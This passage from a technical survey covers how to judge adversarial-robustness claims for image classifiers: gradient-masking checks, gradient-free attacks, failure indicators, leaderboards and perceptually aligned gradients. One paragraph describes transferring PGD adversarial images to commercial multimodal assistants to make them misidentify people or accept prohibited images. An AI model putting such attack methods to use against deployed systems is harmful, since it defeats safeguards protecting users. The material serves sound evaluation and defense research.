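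In *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, white-box attacks had strong effects and transfer attacks had almost none, which the study cites as evidence against gradient masking. This is only weak evidence, because even a poor white-box attack can beat a transfer attack that does nothing. The study leaves query attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work. Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can do better on average and still miss images that a black-box attack breaks.

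An attack with no perturbation limit should succeed on every image, because pixel changes of up to 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale are enough to turn any photograph into a plain grey square, and no classifier can do better than guessing on those. Defense-GAN failed this check because, in its designers' tests, an attack with no limit fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time. But passing requires only that the gradients eventually guide the attack to a misclassified image. They may still point in the wrong direction within 8/255 of the original image, where the robustness claim applies.

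If random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack missed, the attack overlooked some that were easy to find. Finding nothing is much less informative. Suppose a model is linear, and the margin between two classes depends equally strongly, with weight w, on each of the 3,072 colour values. One gradient step moves every value by ε in the harmful direction and reduces the margin by 3,072·ε·w. In a random sample, most of the changes cancel out, and even the best of 100,000 samples reduces the margin by only about 140·ε·w. This model has no gradient masking, yet for most margins between those two numbers, sampling would miss adversarial examples that a single gradient step finds.

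Finally, an attack should succeed more often as ε grows, because the larger region contains the smaller one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found one network on which Auto-PGD did not steadily improve as ε grew. A masked model can pass this check too, because masking may cause the attack to miss many adversarial examples at every ε even if it finds more as ε grows.

The feature scattering defense comes close to passing all the checks that Gomes ran, although in tests by Ma and colleagues its accuracy was more than 30 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. The table compares it with a strong adversarially trained network.

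| Attack | Feature scattering | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, 8/255 | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Gradient-free attack, 8/255 | 67.0% | 70.0% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 61.5% | 37.0% |
| PGD, no limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 39.0% | 61.5% |

PGD beats the single-step attack, success rises with the perturbation limit, and the unlimited attack always succeeds. The gradient-free attack beats PGD by half a point, too little to mean much. A careful reader might notice that doubling the limit lowered feature scattering's accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 28 for the other network. But a tester who checked only whether accuracy fell would have accepted a PGD figure at least 28 points too high.

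### One paper's set of checks

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, ran all five checks on a defense with two networks. The first classifies the image, and the second estimates how an attack may have changed the answer and corrects it. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 unless stated otherwise:

| Check | Reported result |
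|---|---|
| Iterative against single-step | 44.83% accuracy after 40 PGD steps, 76.81% after one |
| White-box against transfer | PGD: 44.83% against 70.13%; AutoAttack: 39.43% against 67.30% |
| No effective limit | 0% accuracy |
| 100,000 random points around each image that survived PGD | No adversarial examples |
| Limits of 8, 16, 32 and 64 (out of 255) | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% |

They conclude that the method does not use gradient masking. The results rule out some gross failures, such as gradients that are zero everywhere. But the comparison with a single step is less demanding than it looks. If that step was the same size as each of the 40 PGD steps (0.007), it covered less than a quarter of the allowed distance.

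The same paper also shows that passing the checks does not guarantee an accurate result. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.43%, so the PGD figure that had passed every check was at least 5.4 points too high. The defense's lead over ordinary adversarial training fell from 2.45 points under PGD to 0.42 points under AutoAttack, which is less than the standard deviation of either method's result.

The discrepancy is larger in tests that limited the Euclidean size of the change to 0.5. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.00% on the ordinary adversarially trained network but only to 43.17% on the new defense, where another attack, DDN, reduced it to 10.63%. The Carlini–Wagner attack therefore missed adversarial examples for about a third of all test images. Since it worked on the other network, something about the defense may be interfering with it. The five checks could not detect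 this because none of them used a Euclidean attack.

### Attacking without gradients

A tester who suspects masking can run an attack that does not need gradients. Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which estimates the slope from the loss alone. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, measures the loss at a distance δ on either side of the current image, and computes

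estimated gradient = v · [ L(x + δv) − L(x − δv) ] / 2δ

SPSA estimates the gradient from the difference in loss between two points whose separation is set by δ, and it averages many such estimates before each update. Because δ is not vanishingly small, the two points can fall on different steps of a staircase function whose true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

With SPSA, they lowered the accuracy of PixelDefend from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 75% is higher than the figure in the ICLR study because it comes from a weaker transfer attack. They also lowered accuracy from 15% to 0% at 2/255 for an ImageNet classifier that compresses each image as a JPEG. The same paper reports that two other defenses, the noise-removing network and random resizing, collapsed, but the attacks on them used gradients through the whole system.

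With adversarial training, by contrast, accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. This is good evidence that the network's robustness to PGD was not simply due to masked gradients, though Uesato and colleagues call it "far from conclusive".

Gradient-free attacks can also expose masking that arises by chance during training. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some training runs of TRADES produced networks with much higher accuracy under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Most of the difference came from Square Attack, the only part of AutoAttack that does not use gradients. Other runs with the same settings did not show this gap. A clean result for one network therefore does not rule out masking in another network trained the same way.

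A failed gradient-free attack is harder to interpret, because such attacks are often weak. Carlini and colleagues note that these attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image and do badly on randomized models. In Gomes's tests of the adversarial interpolation defense, accuracy was 73.0% under SPSA, 73.5% under PGD, and 39.0% under AutoAttack. The agreement between SPSA and PGD was misleading, because both had missed the same large group of adversarial examples.

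Designers can also target these attacks directly. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defense that alters the scores a model returns so that slopes estimated from them point in the wrong direction. Averaging over more queries removes random noise but not a consistent bias. Attacks that use only the model's final answer are harder to mislead but much slower.

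### Looking at the loss surface

Researchers often plot the loss around an image to see whether gradients are likely to be useful. They choose two directions, such as the gradient and a random one, and draw the loss as a surface over the plane these directions span. A smooth slope suggests that PGD can make progress, while spikes or flat areas suggest that it may get stuck.

Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction alone. The loss rose quickly and stayed high for an undefended network, and rose slowly for an adversarially trained one. For networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply very close to the image and then fell again, so a single step in that direction overshot the peak.

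*Keep It Real* (2025) measured the roughness of the loss surface for defenses that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. The standard deviation of the loss across the plotted surface was 0.054 for the plain classifier and 0.33 for one of the defenses, which suggests some masking. A version that reconstructed images more realistically had a similar standard deviation, 0.32, but its accuracy under attack was 19.22%, compared with 7.68% for the less realistic version. *Keep It Real* concludes that realism itself improved robustness. The similar roughness makes that explanation more plausible, but it does not show that the attack missed equally many adversarial examples in both cases.

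A plot of the loss covers two of 3,072 directions, so a smooth plot is weak evidence that the rest of the region is smooth. It also shows only the loss the tester chose. For a dummy-class defense, the standard loss could look smooth and still lead the attack to inputs that don't fool the defense.

*Keep It Real* also includes a control that needs no picture. One compression model, Hyperprior, withstood 400 steps of PGD at a high perturbation limit that defeated all the other models. When the researchers replaced its gradient with random noise, the attack did about as well. The real gradient was therefore no more useful to the attack than noise, which shows that the model's apparent robustness came from masking.

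Another approach is to check whether the computed gradient is correct. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a defense for ImageNet classifiers, compares the slope predicted by the gradient with the measured change in loss a short distance to either side of the image. The two agreed closely in ten random directions per image, and the gradients neither vanished nor exploded, so the paper infers that the gradients are informative. But the largest distance tested was 0.01, while the corners of the 8/255 region around even a small CIFAR-10 image are about 1.7 away. The test can rule out gradients that are wrong at the starting point, but an attack that follows a correct gradient from there can still stop at a local maximum below the highest loss in the region.

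### Indicators of attack failure

Instead of examining the model, a tester can examine the attack while it runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic warnings:

- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- **Unstable predictions:** tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average.
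- **Silent success:** the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one.
- **Incomplete optimization:** the loss was still improving noticeably during the last ten steps.
- **Transfer failure:** the result fools a simplified stand-in for the model but not the model itself.
- **Unconstrained attack failure:** the attack fails even without a limit on the change.

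Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The transfer indicator could probably have exposed the problem with dummy-class defenses. A tester could have used the network's 20 separate outputs as the stand-in and seen that many attacks changed the top output without changing the final answer.

The indicators were tried on seven defenses whose published tests were unreliable, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator gave a warning for every defense, and the attacks were then fixed accordingly. The table also shows how Auto-PGD did with two losses.

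| Defense | Original test | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
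| Classifier with a "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither loss was reliably better, and on four defenses their results differed by more than 15 points. The indicators gave no warnings on the two control networks, an undefended one with 0% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. This is encouraging, but the team mostly chose defenses that others had already broken, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect known kinds of failure but doesn't estimate how often they miss new ones.

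Pintor and colleagues then examined six models from recent papers, most of which are on RobustBench. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But Gomes tested what appear to be three of the same models and found 0.0% accuracy under PGD with no limit. The outcome evidently depends on how the tester sets up the unlimited attack. Even when the warning is correct, it shows only that this attack could be stronger, and the accuracy measured at 8/255 could still be very close to the true value.

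They also caution against reading too much into the absence of warnings. They compare their method to software testing, which can fix known problems without showing that a program has no bugs.

### Measuring masking on a scale

The usual checks give yes-or-no answers. Gomes looked for measures that would also show how severe the masking is, and found two that worked well. One compares the direction of a single gradient step with the direction of PGD's final change to the image. The other compares the changes PGD has made to the image after successive steps. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

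For most of the published defenses, the first measure was between 0.65 and 0.77. It set apart both defenses whose accuracy had collapsed under AutoAttack, with feature scattering at 0.48 and adversarial interpolation at 0.45. The network that kept 77.0% accuracy after a single step scored only 0.07.

But an ordinary undefended network scored 0.06, although PGD broke every image. A low score therefore means the gradient changes direction a lot, and PGD can sometimes succeed despite that. A high score is not conclusive either, because the measure is based on the assumption that PGD's end point is the best available. If the first gradient points toward the same suboptimal peak that PGD reaches, the score will be high. Gomes also notes that the values depend on the network's architecture, so a tester needs a robust network of the same type for comparison.

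More recent work tries to combine such tools. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a program that screens models for masking before running computationally intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masking. The share of masked models that the program failed to flag matters more for interpreting a clean result, because 92% of a screen's warnings could be correct even if it missed most cases. Talluri also notes that no single procedure yet covers both deterministic and randomized defenses, let alone systems that combine text and images.

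### How much a clean result should count

*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) uses these checks as researchers often do. Accuracy fell as the perturbation limit grew, PGD beat the single-step attack, and PGD eventually succeeded on every image. The paper infers that the model has no obfuscated gradients and that "our evaluations are reliable". The results partly support the claim about gradients, since they make several common forms of masking less likely. They do not establish that the evaluations are reliable, because an attack can fail for other reasons, including an unsuitable loss or adversarial examples that can be reached from very few starting points.

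The more often misleading evaluations fail a check, the more a passed check should reassure a reader. Suppose half of all evaluations of new defenses are misleading, meaning they overstate robust accuracy by more than five percentage points, and a set of checks catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Of every 1,000 evaluations, 200 misleading ones and 475 sound ones would pass, so passing would lower the probability that an evaluation is misleading from 50% to about 30%. If the checks caught only 20% of misleading evaluations, passing would lower it to about 46%.

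A failed check is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Under the first set of assumptions, 300 misleading evaluations and 25 sound ones would fail, so the probability of a large error would rise to 92%. Carlini and colleagues describe their longer checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and say that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every item.

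These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real catch rate. Estimates based on defenses that have already been broken are too high, because researchers designed the checks with those failures in mind. Published results are biased too, because designers usually respond to a failed check by changing the attack or the defense until the check passes. The misleading evaluations that get published are therefore mostly ones the checks cannot catch.

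## Simplicity of the defense and survival under repeated attack

A defense can pass the usual checks for gradient masking and still be far less robust than it looks, so testers also consider the defense itself. For example, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of one of the thirteen defenses they attacked, but not to zero, and explained why they doubted that a better attack would lower it much further. The defense was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and changing inputs to raise the score of a class produced recognizable images of that class. Their attack was also simple, which left little room for mistakes. Using 200 steps and 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

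### The argument from simplicity

The argument works best for a network that differs from an ordinary one only in its training. Such a network is differentiable from the pixels to the class scores, so PGD can follow the gradient of the function it is attacking. The network predicts the class with the highest score, so the attacker knows to raise a wrong class's score above the right one's. The network also has no extra code that could contain an unnoticed bug or produce useless gradients. If a competent tester still finds few adversarial examples, a likely explanation is that few exist.

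Adversarial training is the standard example of a simple defense. It uses PGD during training, but the finished network runs like any other. RobustBench requires some of this simplicity. It excludes models that use randomness or run an optimization loop in the forward pass, on the grounds that such defenses often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

The defense that Tramèr and colleagues called simple also exposes a weakness in the argument. It adds ten detectors, one per class, to an ordinary classifier. The classifier assigns the image a class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. The detectors are standard adversarially trained networks, and the designers had tested the whole system with an attack tailored to it. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defense to withstand their own attacks.

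The designers' attack first made the classifier predict a wrong class, then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. But that detector might not match the predicted class, in which case raising its score did not help. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time, made the classifier predict it, and then raised the score of the matching detector. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defense, which classifies with the detectors alone, it fell from 55% to 37%.

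The defense was just as simple when its accuracy was measured at 30%, so its simplicity did not prevent an error of at least 19 points. It did make the error easy to find, because anyone could compare the loss with the rule for accepting an image. Simplicity is therefore evidence that a tester could run a strong attack, but it doesn't show that the tester did.

### What the other defenses added

Most of the other twelve defenses were more complicated. Three processed each image before classifying it, three combined several networks, and three tried to detect adversarial examples. Of the remaining three, one used a generative model, one used an unusual activation function, and one used an unusual training loss. For three of the thirteen, the designers had run no adaptive attack.

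The table shows six of the defenses on CIFAR-10. The limit was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defense | What it changes | What the new attack did | Earlier accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | Averaged gradients over 20,000 nearby points | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each split the classes into two groups | Removed unstable calculations | 57% | Under 5% |
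| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ from one another | Took larger and more numerous steps, then switched method | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network toward a fixed vector for each class | Aimed directly at each vector | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference | Averages answers over blends with other images | Followed gradients through the blending | About 57% | 43.9% |
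| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | Averaged gradients over 40 random deletions | 50% | 32% |

*ME-Net* (2019) tested this version at length, reporting 52.6% accuracy after 100 attack steps and 51.9% after 1,000, compared with 45.0% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. But each step used the gradient from a single random deletion. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 deletions, accuracy fell to 32%, while the same architecture kept over 40% with adversarial training alone. They suggest that the random deletions had also weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned from poor adversarial examples.

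Ensemble diversity was much simpler: it averages several ordinary networks, and nothing in its training objective seemed likely to mask gradients. Its designers had tested it with only ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the allowed distance. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, where it levelled off. Running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then used an attack that starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. Repeating this attack a few times lowered accuracy to 0%. Standard tools broke the defense, but a tester who used only PGD and stopped at the plateau would have overstated its accuracy by ten points.

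Two other cases support the concern about bugs. The error-correcting defense's code computed a chain of logarithms and exponentials, and rounding errors in that chain probably ruined the gradient. The evaluation of one detector used a custom version of PGD that left out the sign function, so the steps became tiny whenever the model was confident. The evaluation's adaptive attack also summed four losses, which are hard to optimize together. Tramèr and colleagues instead generated a confidently misclassified image and searched along the line between it and the original for a point the detector would accept. This lowered accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10.

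Tramèr and colleagues chose these thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample. If they were, we could be 95% confident that a similar team could defeat at least 79% of such defenses. The study also did not include an ordinary adversarially trained classifier for comparison. It is strong evidence against taking designers' own adaptive tests at face value, but weaker evidence that simple defenses fail less often.

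### Plain networks and added components on RobustBench

RobustBench allows a rough comparison because it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For eleven adversarially trained networks with no added component, the designers also ran an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. This attack lowered the AutoAttack figure by 0.01 to 0.13 points.

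The results differ for three models that add one of two components to a network already on the leaderboard. One component, MeanSparse, suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their average values. The other, a neural ODE block, processes features by following a differential equation.

| Added component | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
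|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to make its network more robust, but the strongest known attacks reversed all three gains. They bypassed MeanSparse by approximating its gradient, and defeated the neural ODE block partly by transferring adversarial examples from the network without it. The 75.28% that had been the leaderboard's highest AutoAttack score therefore overstated robustness by at least 2.2 points.

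The comparison is not entirely fair, because attackers have more reason to examine a model with an unusual component. Some of the plain networks might also lose accuracy if someone studied them as closely. Still, the results fit the argument from simplicity. A standard set of attacks does nearly as well as anything else on plain networks, but it can miss a lot when a component interferes with the attacks.

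The pattern depends on a strong set of attacks. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation also produce ordinary networks, yet their accuracy under PGD was more than 30 points too high. A plain architecture is therefore weak evidence that a result from PGD alone is accurate.

### A simple network trained to defeat a simple attack

Single-step adversarial training shows how a network with no added parts can still give misleading test results. It replaces PGD during training with one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. A network can achieve low loss on the resulting examples by becoming robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. Its loss can instead curve so sharply around each image that the gradient at the image poorly predicts the loss elsewhere in the allowed region. The single step then produces a harmless image even though harmful changes exist.

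Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the second outcome in an ImageNet classifier after single-step training. The average cosine similarity between the directions of a single step and a multi-step attack was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the trained one. The trained network's gradient pointed the wrong way but had not vanished, since it was larger on average than the ordinary network's.

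With a perturbation limit of 16/256, a single-step attack on the trained network gave an error rate of 26.6%. Single-step adversarial examples made on a different, undefended network gave 36.3%, so an attacker with full access to the trained network did almost ten points worse than one with no access. Examples made on the trained network were also weak against other networks, which suggests that training had weakened the single-step attack instead of making the network more robust. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the single-step attack much stronger, and multi-step attacks also worked.

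Gomes tested a more extreme example, a network trained against a single-step attack, and PGD broke it completely. Adversarial training with PGD also rewards masking, since a network could in principle lower its training loss by making PGD fail. A multi-step attack is harder to defeat than a single-step one, but masking still appeared in some TRADES runs. An argument from simplicity therefore has to cover the training procedure as well as the finished network.

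### A differentiable front end that stops gradient attacks

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a shortcut that carries the input past the intermediate layers. Designers normally use such shortcuts to help gradients flow. They adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data and with a learning rate of around one millionth.

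These are their results for one undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with the front end, at 8/255, on 500 images:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 1% |
| PGD with gradients that bypass the front end | 0% |

The front end barely changes the image, so the last attack computes gradients as if it were absent. Without the front end, ordinary PGD reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical problems and attribute the result to gradient masking, though they do not fully explain how the training causes it. The method worked on all three datasets and every type of network they tried.

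Square Attack quickly breaks the single model, so the full AutoAttack would have shown that it isn't robust. To test whether a defense could withstand Square Attack too, the team built a group of three such models and picked one at random for each query. When the underlying classifiers were adversarially trained at a small limit of 2/255, the group's accuracy at 8/255 was 90.8% under a version of AutoAttack that included Square Attack, but 18.2% on adversarial examples made without the front ends. RobustBench would reject this model because it is randomized, but users who run AutoAttack themselves may overlook its warning about randomized models.

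The front end and the classifier together form one differentiable network, so the front end could be described as the network's first few layers. It could also be described as an added component, which would mean the defense was never simple. Which description a reader accepts depends partly on how the designers present it. It is more useful for a tester to ask whether anything in the design or training could make gradients less useful, and here the front end's unusual training was a reason to investigate.

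### One model under attack for years

Adversarial training has also withstood repeated attacks, which is a reason to trust it separate from its simplicity. A new defense has no such record even if it is simple, and a complicated defense could gain one if enough people tried and failed to break it.

Public challenges by Mądry and colleagues make part of this history easy to follow, because each used one fixed network. The *mnist challenge* (2017) invited attacks on a network for handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3. The organizers published the weights in October 2017, and the best white-box results then developed as follows:

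| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one start | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| August 2019 | Attack on each wrong class in turn | 88.36% |
| February 2020 | PGD with more diverse starts | 88.13% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The 2017 figure with restarts was thus at least 1.6 points too high. From February 2020 to August 2021, the lowest accuracy under attack fell by at most 0.13 points, or 13 images out of 10,000. At that rate, it would take more than 20 years to fall another two points. The challenge closed to new entries in May 2022.

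The *cifar10 challenge* (2017) followed the same format at a limit of 8. While the weights were secret, attackers had to rely on transfer attacks, and the lowest accuracy was 63.39%. When the weights became public in December 2017, PGD lowered it to 47.04%. A new attack lowered it to 44.71% in August 2018. AutoAttack's figure of 44.04%, for what appears to be the same network, was still the best known result on RobustBench in April 2026.

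### What a slowing decline shows

The slowdown suggests that known attacks could easily break few of the remaining images. If several hundred more MNIST images had adversarial examples that were only moderately hard to find, one of these attacks would probably have found many of them. For a network like this, it is reasonable to expect the next gradient attack to lower the measured accuracy by tenths of a percentage point.

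The evidence is weaker for methods nobody has tried. Most of the entries use gradients, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples. Progress may also have slowed because researchers lost interest, and a leaderboard wouldn't show this because it records successful attacks but not the effort behind them. In the CIFAR-10 challenge, the model's accuracy dropped 16 points when attackers gained access to the weights, and no trend among transfer attacks would have predicted the size of that drop. A new kind of attack could in principle cause another.

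*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 contest that produced similar agreement among many teams. It drew more than 1,600 teams and 2,500 submissions, and all the targets were adversarially trained image classifiers. In the last two stages, the organizers ran the attacks on 15 secret models to discourage teams from tuning them to particular targets. The top six teams caused average error rates between 50.887% and 51.104%, a spread of about 0.2 percentage points.

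But the rules encouraged efficient attacks more than exhaustive ones. Each attack could compute at most 100 gradients per image on average, and the organizers asked for general methods that would work on any model. At least two of the top three teams built on the same earlier method for choosing diverse starting points.

The winners also skipped images that looked difficult so they could use their limited steps where they were likely to gain more. The third-placed team estimated that about half of all images were easy to break and 40% almost impossible, so it concentrated on the remaining 10%. It dropped an image if a quick attack failed at twice the allowed limit. This made sense in a contest, but whether a measured accuracy is near-tight depends on the images these teams skipped. The close scores show that strong teams reached similar results within the same budget, but they are little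 evidence of what a much longer search would find.

### Why a new defense cannot borrow this record

Designers often add a new component to adversarial training, which has survived many attacks, and present the combination as an improvement. But those attacks were on networks without the component. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations, including the one with k-winners-take-all, were less robust than adversarial training alone. The ICLR 2018 study had found the same for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training.

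Results from earlier attacks can apply more to a new network if it uses standard adversarial training with more data or a larger architecture. The small differences between attacks' results on the eleven plain RobustBench networks suggest that known attacks behave similarly across this family, but each trained network still needs its own test.

Time in public use also cannot replace attempts to break a model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) attacked commercial systems that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by running ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and transferring the resulting images to the commercial systems. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or accept prohibited images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Millions of ordinary uploads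 would not have revealed this weakness, because ordinary users do not search for worst-case inputs.

A new defense needs its own record of failed attacks, and the quality of those attacks matters more than their number. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate robustness comprehensively, because each defense needs an attack designed for it. Their example was AutoAttack, which only partially broke two defenses that they had broken completely by hand. AI agents that can read a defense's code and write new attacks are not limited to a fixed suite, and many such agents could test a new defense seriously within days of its release. Their failure to break it would be more informative than another run of AutoAttack, provided the same agents could break comparable defenses known to be weak.

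## Whether interpretable gradients indicate robustness

Tramèr and colleagues trusted their result on the defense with ten detectors partly because changing images to raise a class's score had produced recognizable pictures of that class. Researchers say that such a model has interpretable, or perceptually aligned, gradients. Many robust models have them, so they make a new defense look more credible. But the designers had reported these images alongside a robust accuracy of 30%, which was at least 19 points too high.

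### The original observation

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as a picture. The picture looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained ones.

They also ran PGD with larger limits than those used in training. One CIFAR-10 network was trained against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value and attacked with changes of up to 0.125, about eight times as large. Attacked images for the robust networks often looked like members of another class, while those for the ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the original.

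A simplified problem in the same paper suggests an explanation. One feature of each input indicates the correct class 95% of the time, and thousands of others are each only weakly related to the class. Suppose there are 3,072 of these weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.054 for one class and −0.054 for the other. The average of all these features identifies the class about 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on it. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.108 can swap the averages of the two classes, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%.

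A robust classifier has to rely on the single strong feature instead. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, so the ordinary classifier's gradient is spread over thousands of faint features, while the robust classifier's gradient is concentrated on the strong feature, which a person might also notice.

### Two inferences from the pictures

The first inference from interpretable gradients is that the attack works. If following the gradient turns a cat into something like a dog, the gradient contains useful information, so masking seems less likely. Tsipras and colleagues drew this conclusion about adversarial training. The second is that the model relies on the features people use, which a tiny change to the pixels should not erase.

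Both inferences can fail. The recognizable images come from attacks with a large perturbation limit. Like the unlimited attack used to check for masking, these attacks can succeed even if the loss is too jagged for PGD to work within 8/255 of the image. A model can also respond to both visible features and faint patterns. The pictures would then show its response to a cat's ears, while an attacker with a small limit could exploit the faint patterns.

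### Robust models without adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether adversarial training alone produces this effect. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network f over many noisy copies of the image:

smoothed f(x) = average of f(x + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

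Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's output over random noise, which prevents the output from changing abruptly and so allows certificates for Euclidean changes. These certificates hold only with high probability because the average is estimated from a sample. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 and ran PGD toward chosen classes, averaging the gradient over 20 noise samples at each step. With changes of Euclidean size up to 40, the attacked images resembled the target classes. More noise tended to produce one coherent object, while less noise scattered parts of the object across the image.

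This is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to adversarial training. It is also a reason to interpret noise-averaged gradients carefully, because averaging an undefended network's gradients over noise gives the gradient of its smoothed version, which is a different and usually more robust model. A clear picture obtained this way is weak evidence about the original network's robustness.

### Robustness off the data manifold

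*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes that gradients look meaningful when a model is much less sensitive to changes off the data manifold than to changes along it. The data manifold is the small part of the space of possible pixel values that natural images occupy, and it is roughly a curved surface. A small change along this surface gives another plausible image, while a change away from it adds something like static.

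For very small noise u, the change in the model's output f is approximately ∇f · u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². The off-manifold part of the noise accounts for σ²‖∇f_off‖² of this, where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points away from the manifold. The off-manifold share of the model's sensitivity is therefore

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

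This is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. A small value means both that the model is relatively robust to off-manifold noise and that its gradient lies almost along the manifold.

The result concerns a ratio, so it doesn't constrain the gradient's size. Suppose two models are nearly linear around an image and prefer the correct class by a margin of 2. Their margin gradients point in the same direction, but the absolute values of the entries add up to 20 in one model and 200 in the other. An attacker needs to change each colour value by 0.1 to fool the first model and by 0.01 to fool the second. With a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, only the first model is robust on this image. Yet their gradient pictures would be identical after the rescaling that researchers normally apply before display.

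Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 to various levels of robustness, using penalties on large gradients, randomized smoothing and other methods. They compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns which changes make a noisy image more realistic. Similarity rose with robustness up to a point and then fell. The most strongly regularized networks had become insensitive even to meaningful changes and had lost much of their accuracy.

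Two other studies also found more human-like structure in more robust models. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that the gradients attackers use to reconstruct private training images generally contained more recognizable structure when the model was more robust. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the inputs that a model assigns to a given class. Alignment was at about chance level for ordinary models and only slightly higher for the most robust ones. So even where the trend holds, one of the most robust models available can still differ greatly from human perception.

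### Training for interpretable gradients

These studies start with robust models and look at their gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction by training networks to have interpretable gradients without showing them any adversarial examples. For each training image and each class, they chose a target direction g and added a penalty to the usual loss:

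loss = cross-entropy + λ · (sum over classes of [1 − cosine similarity between the class score's gradient and g])

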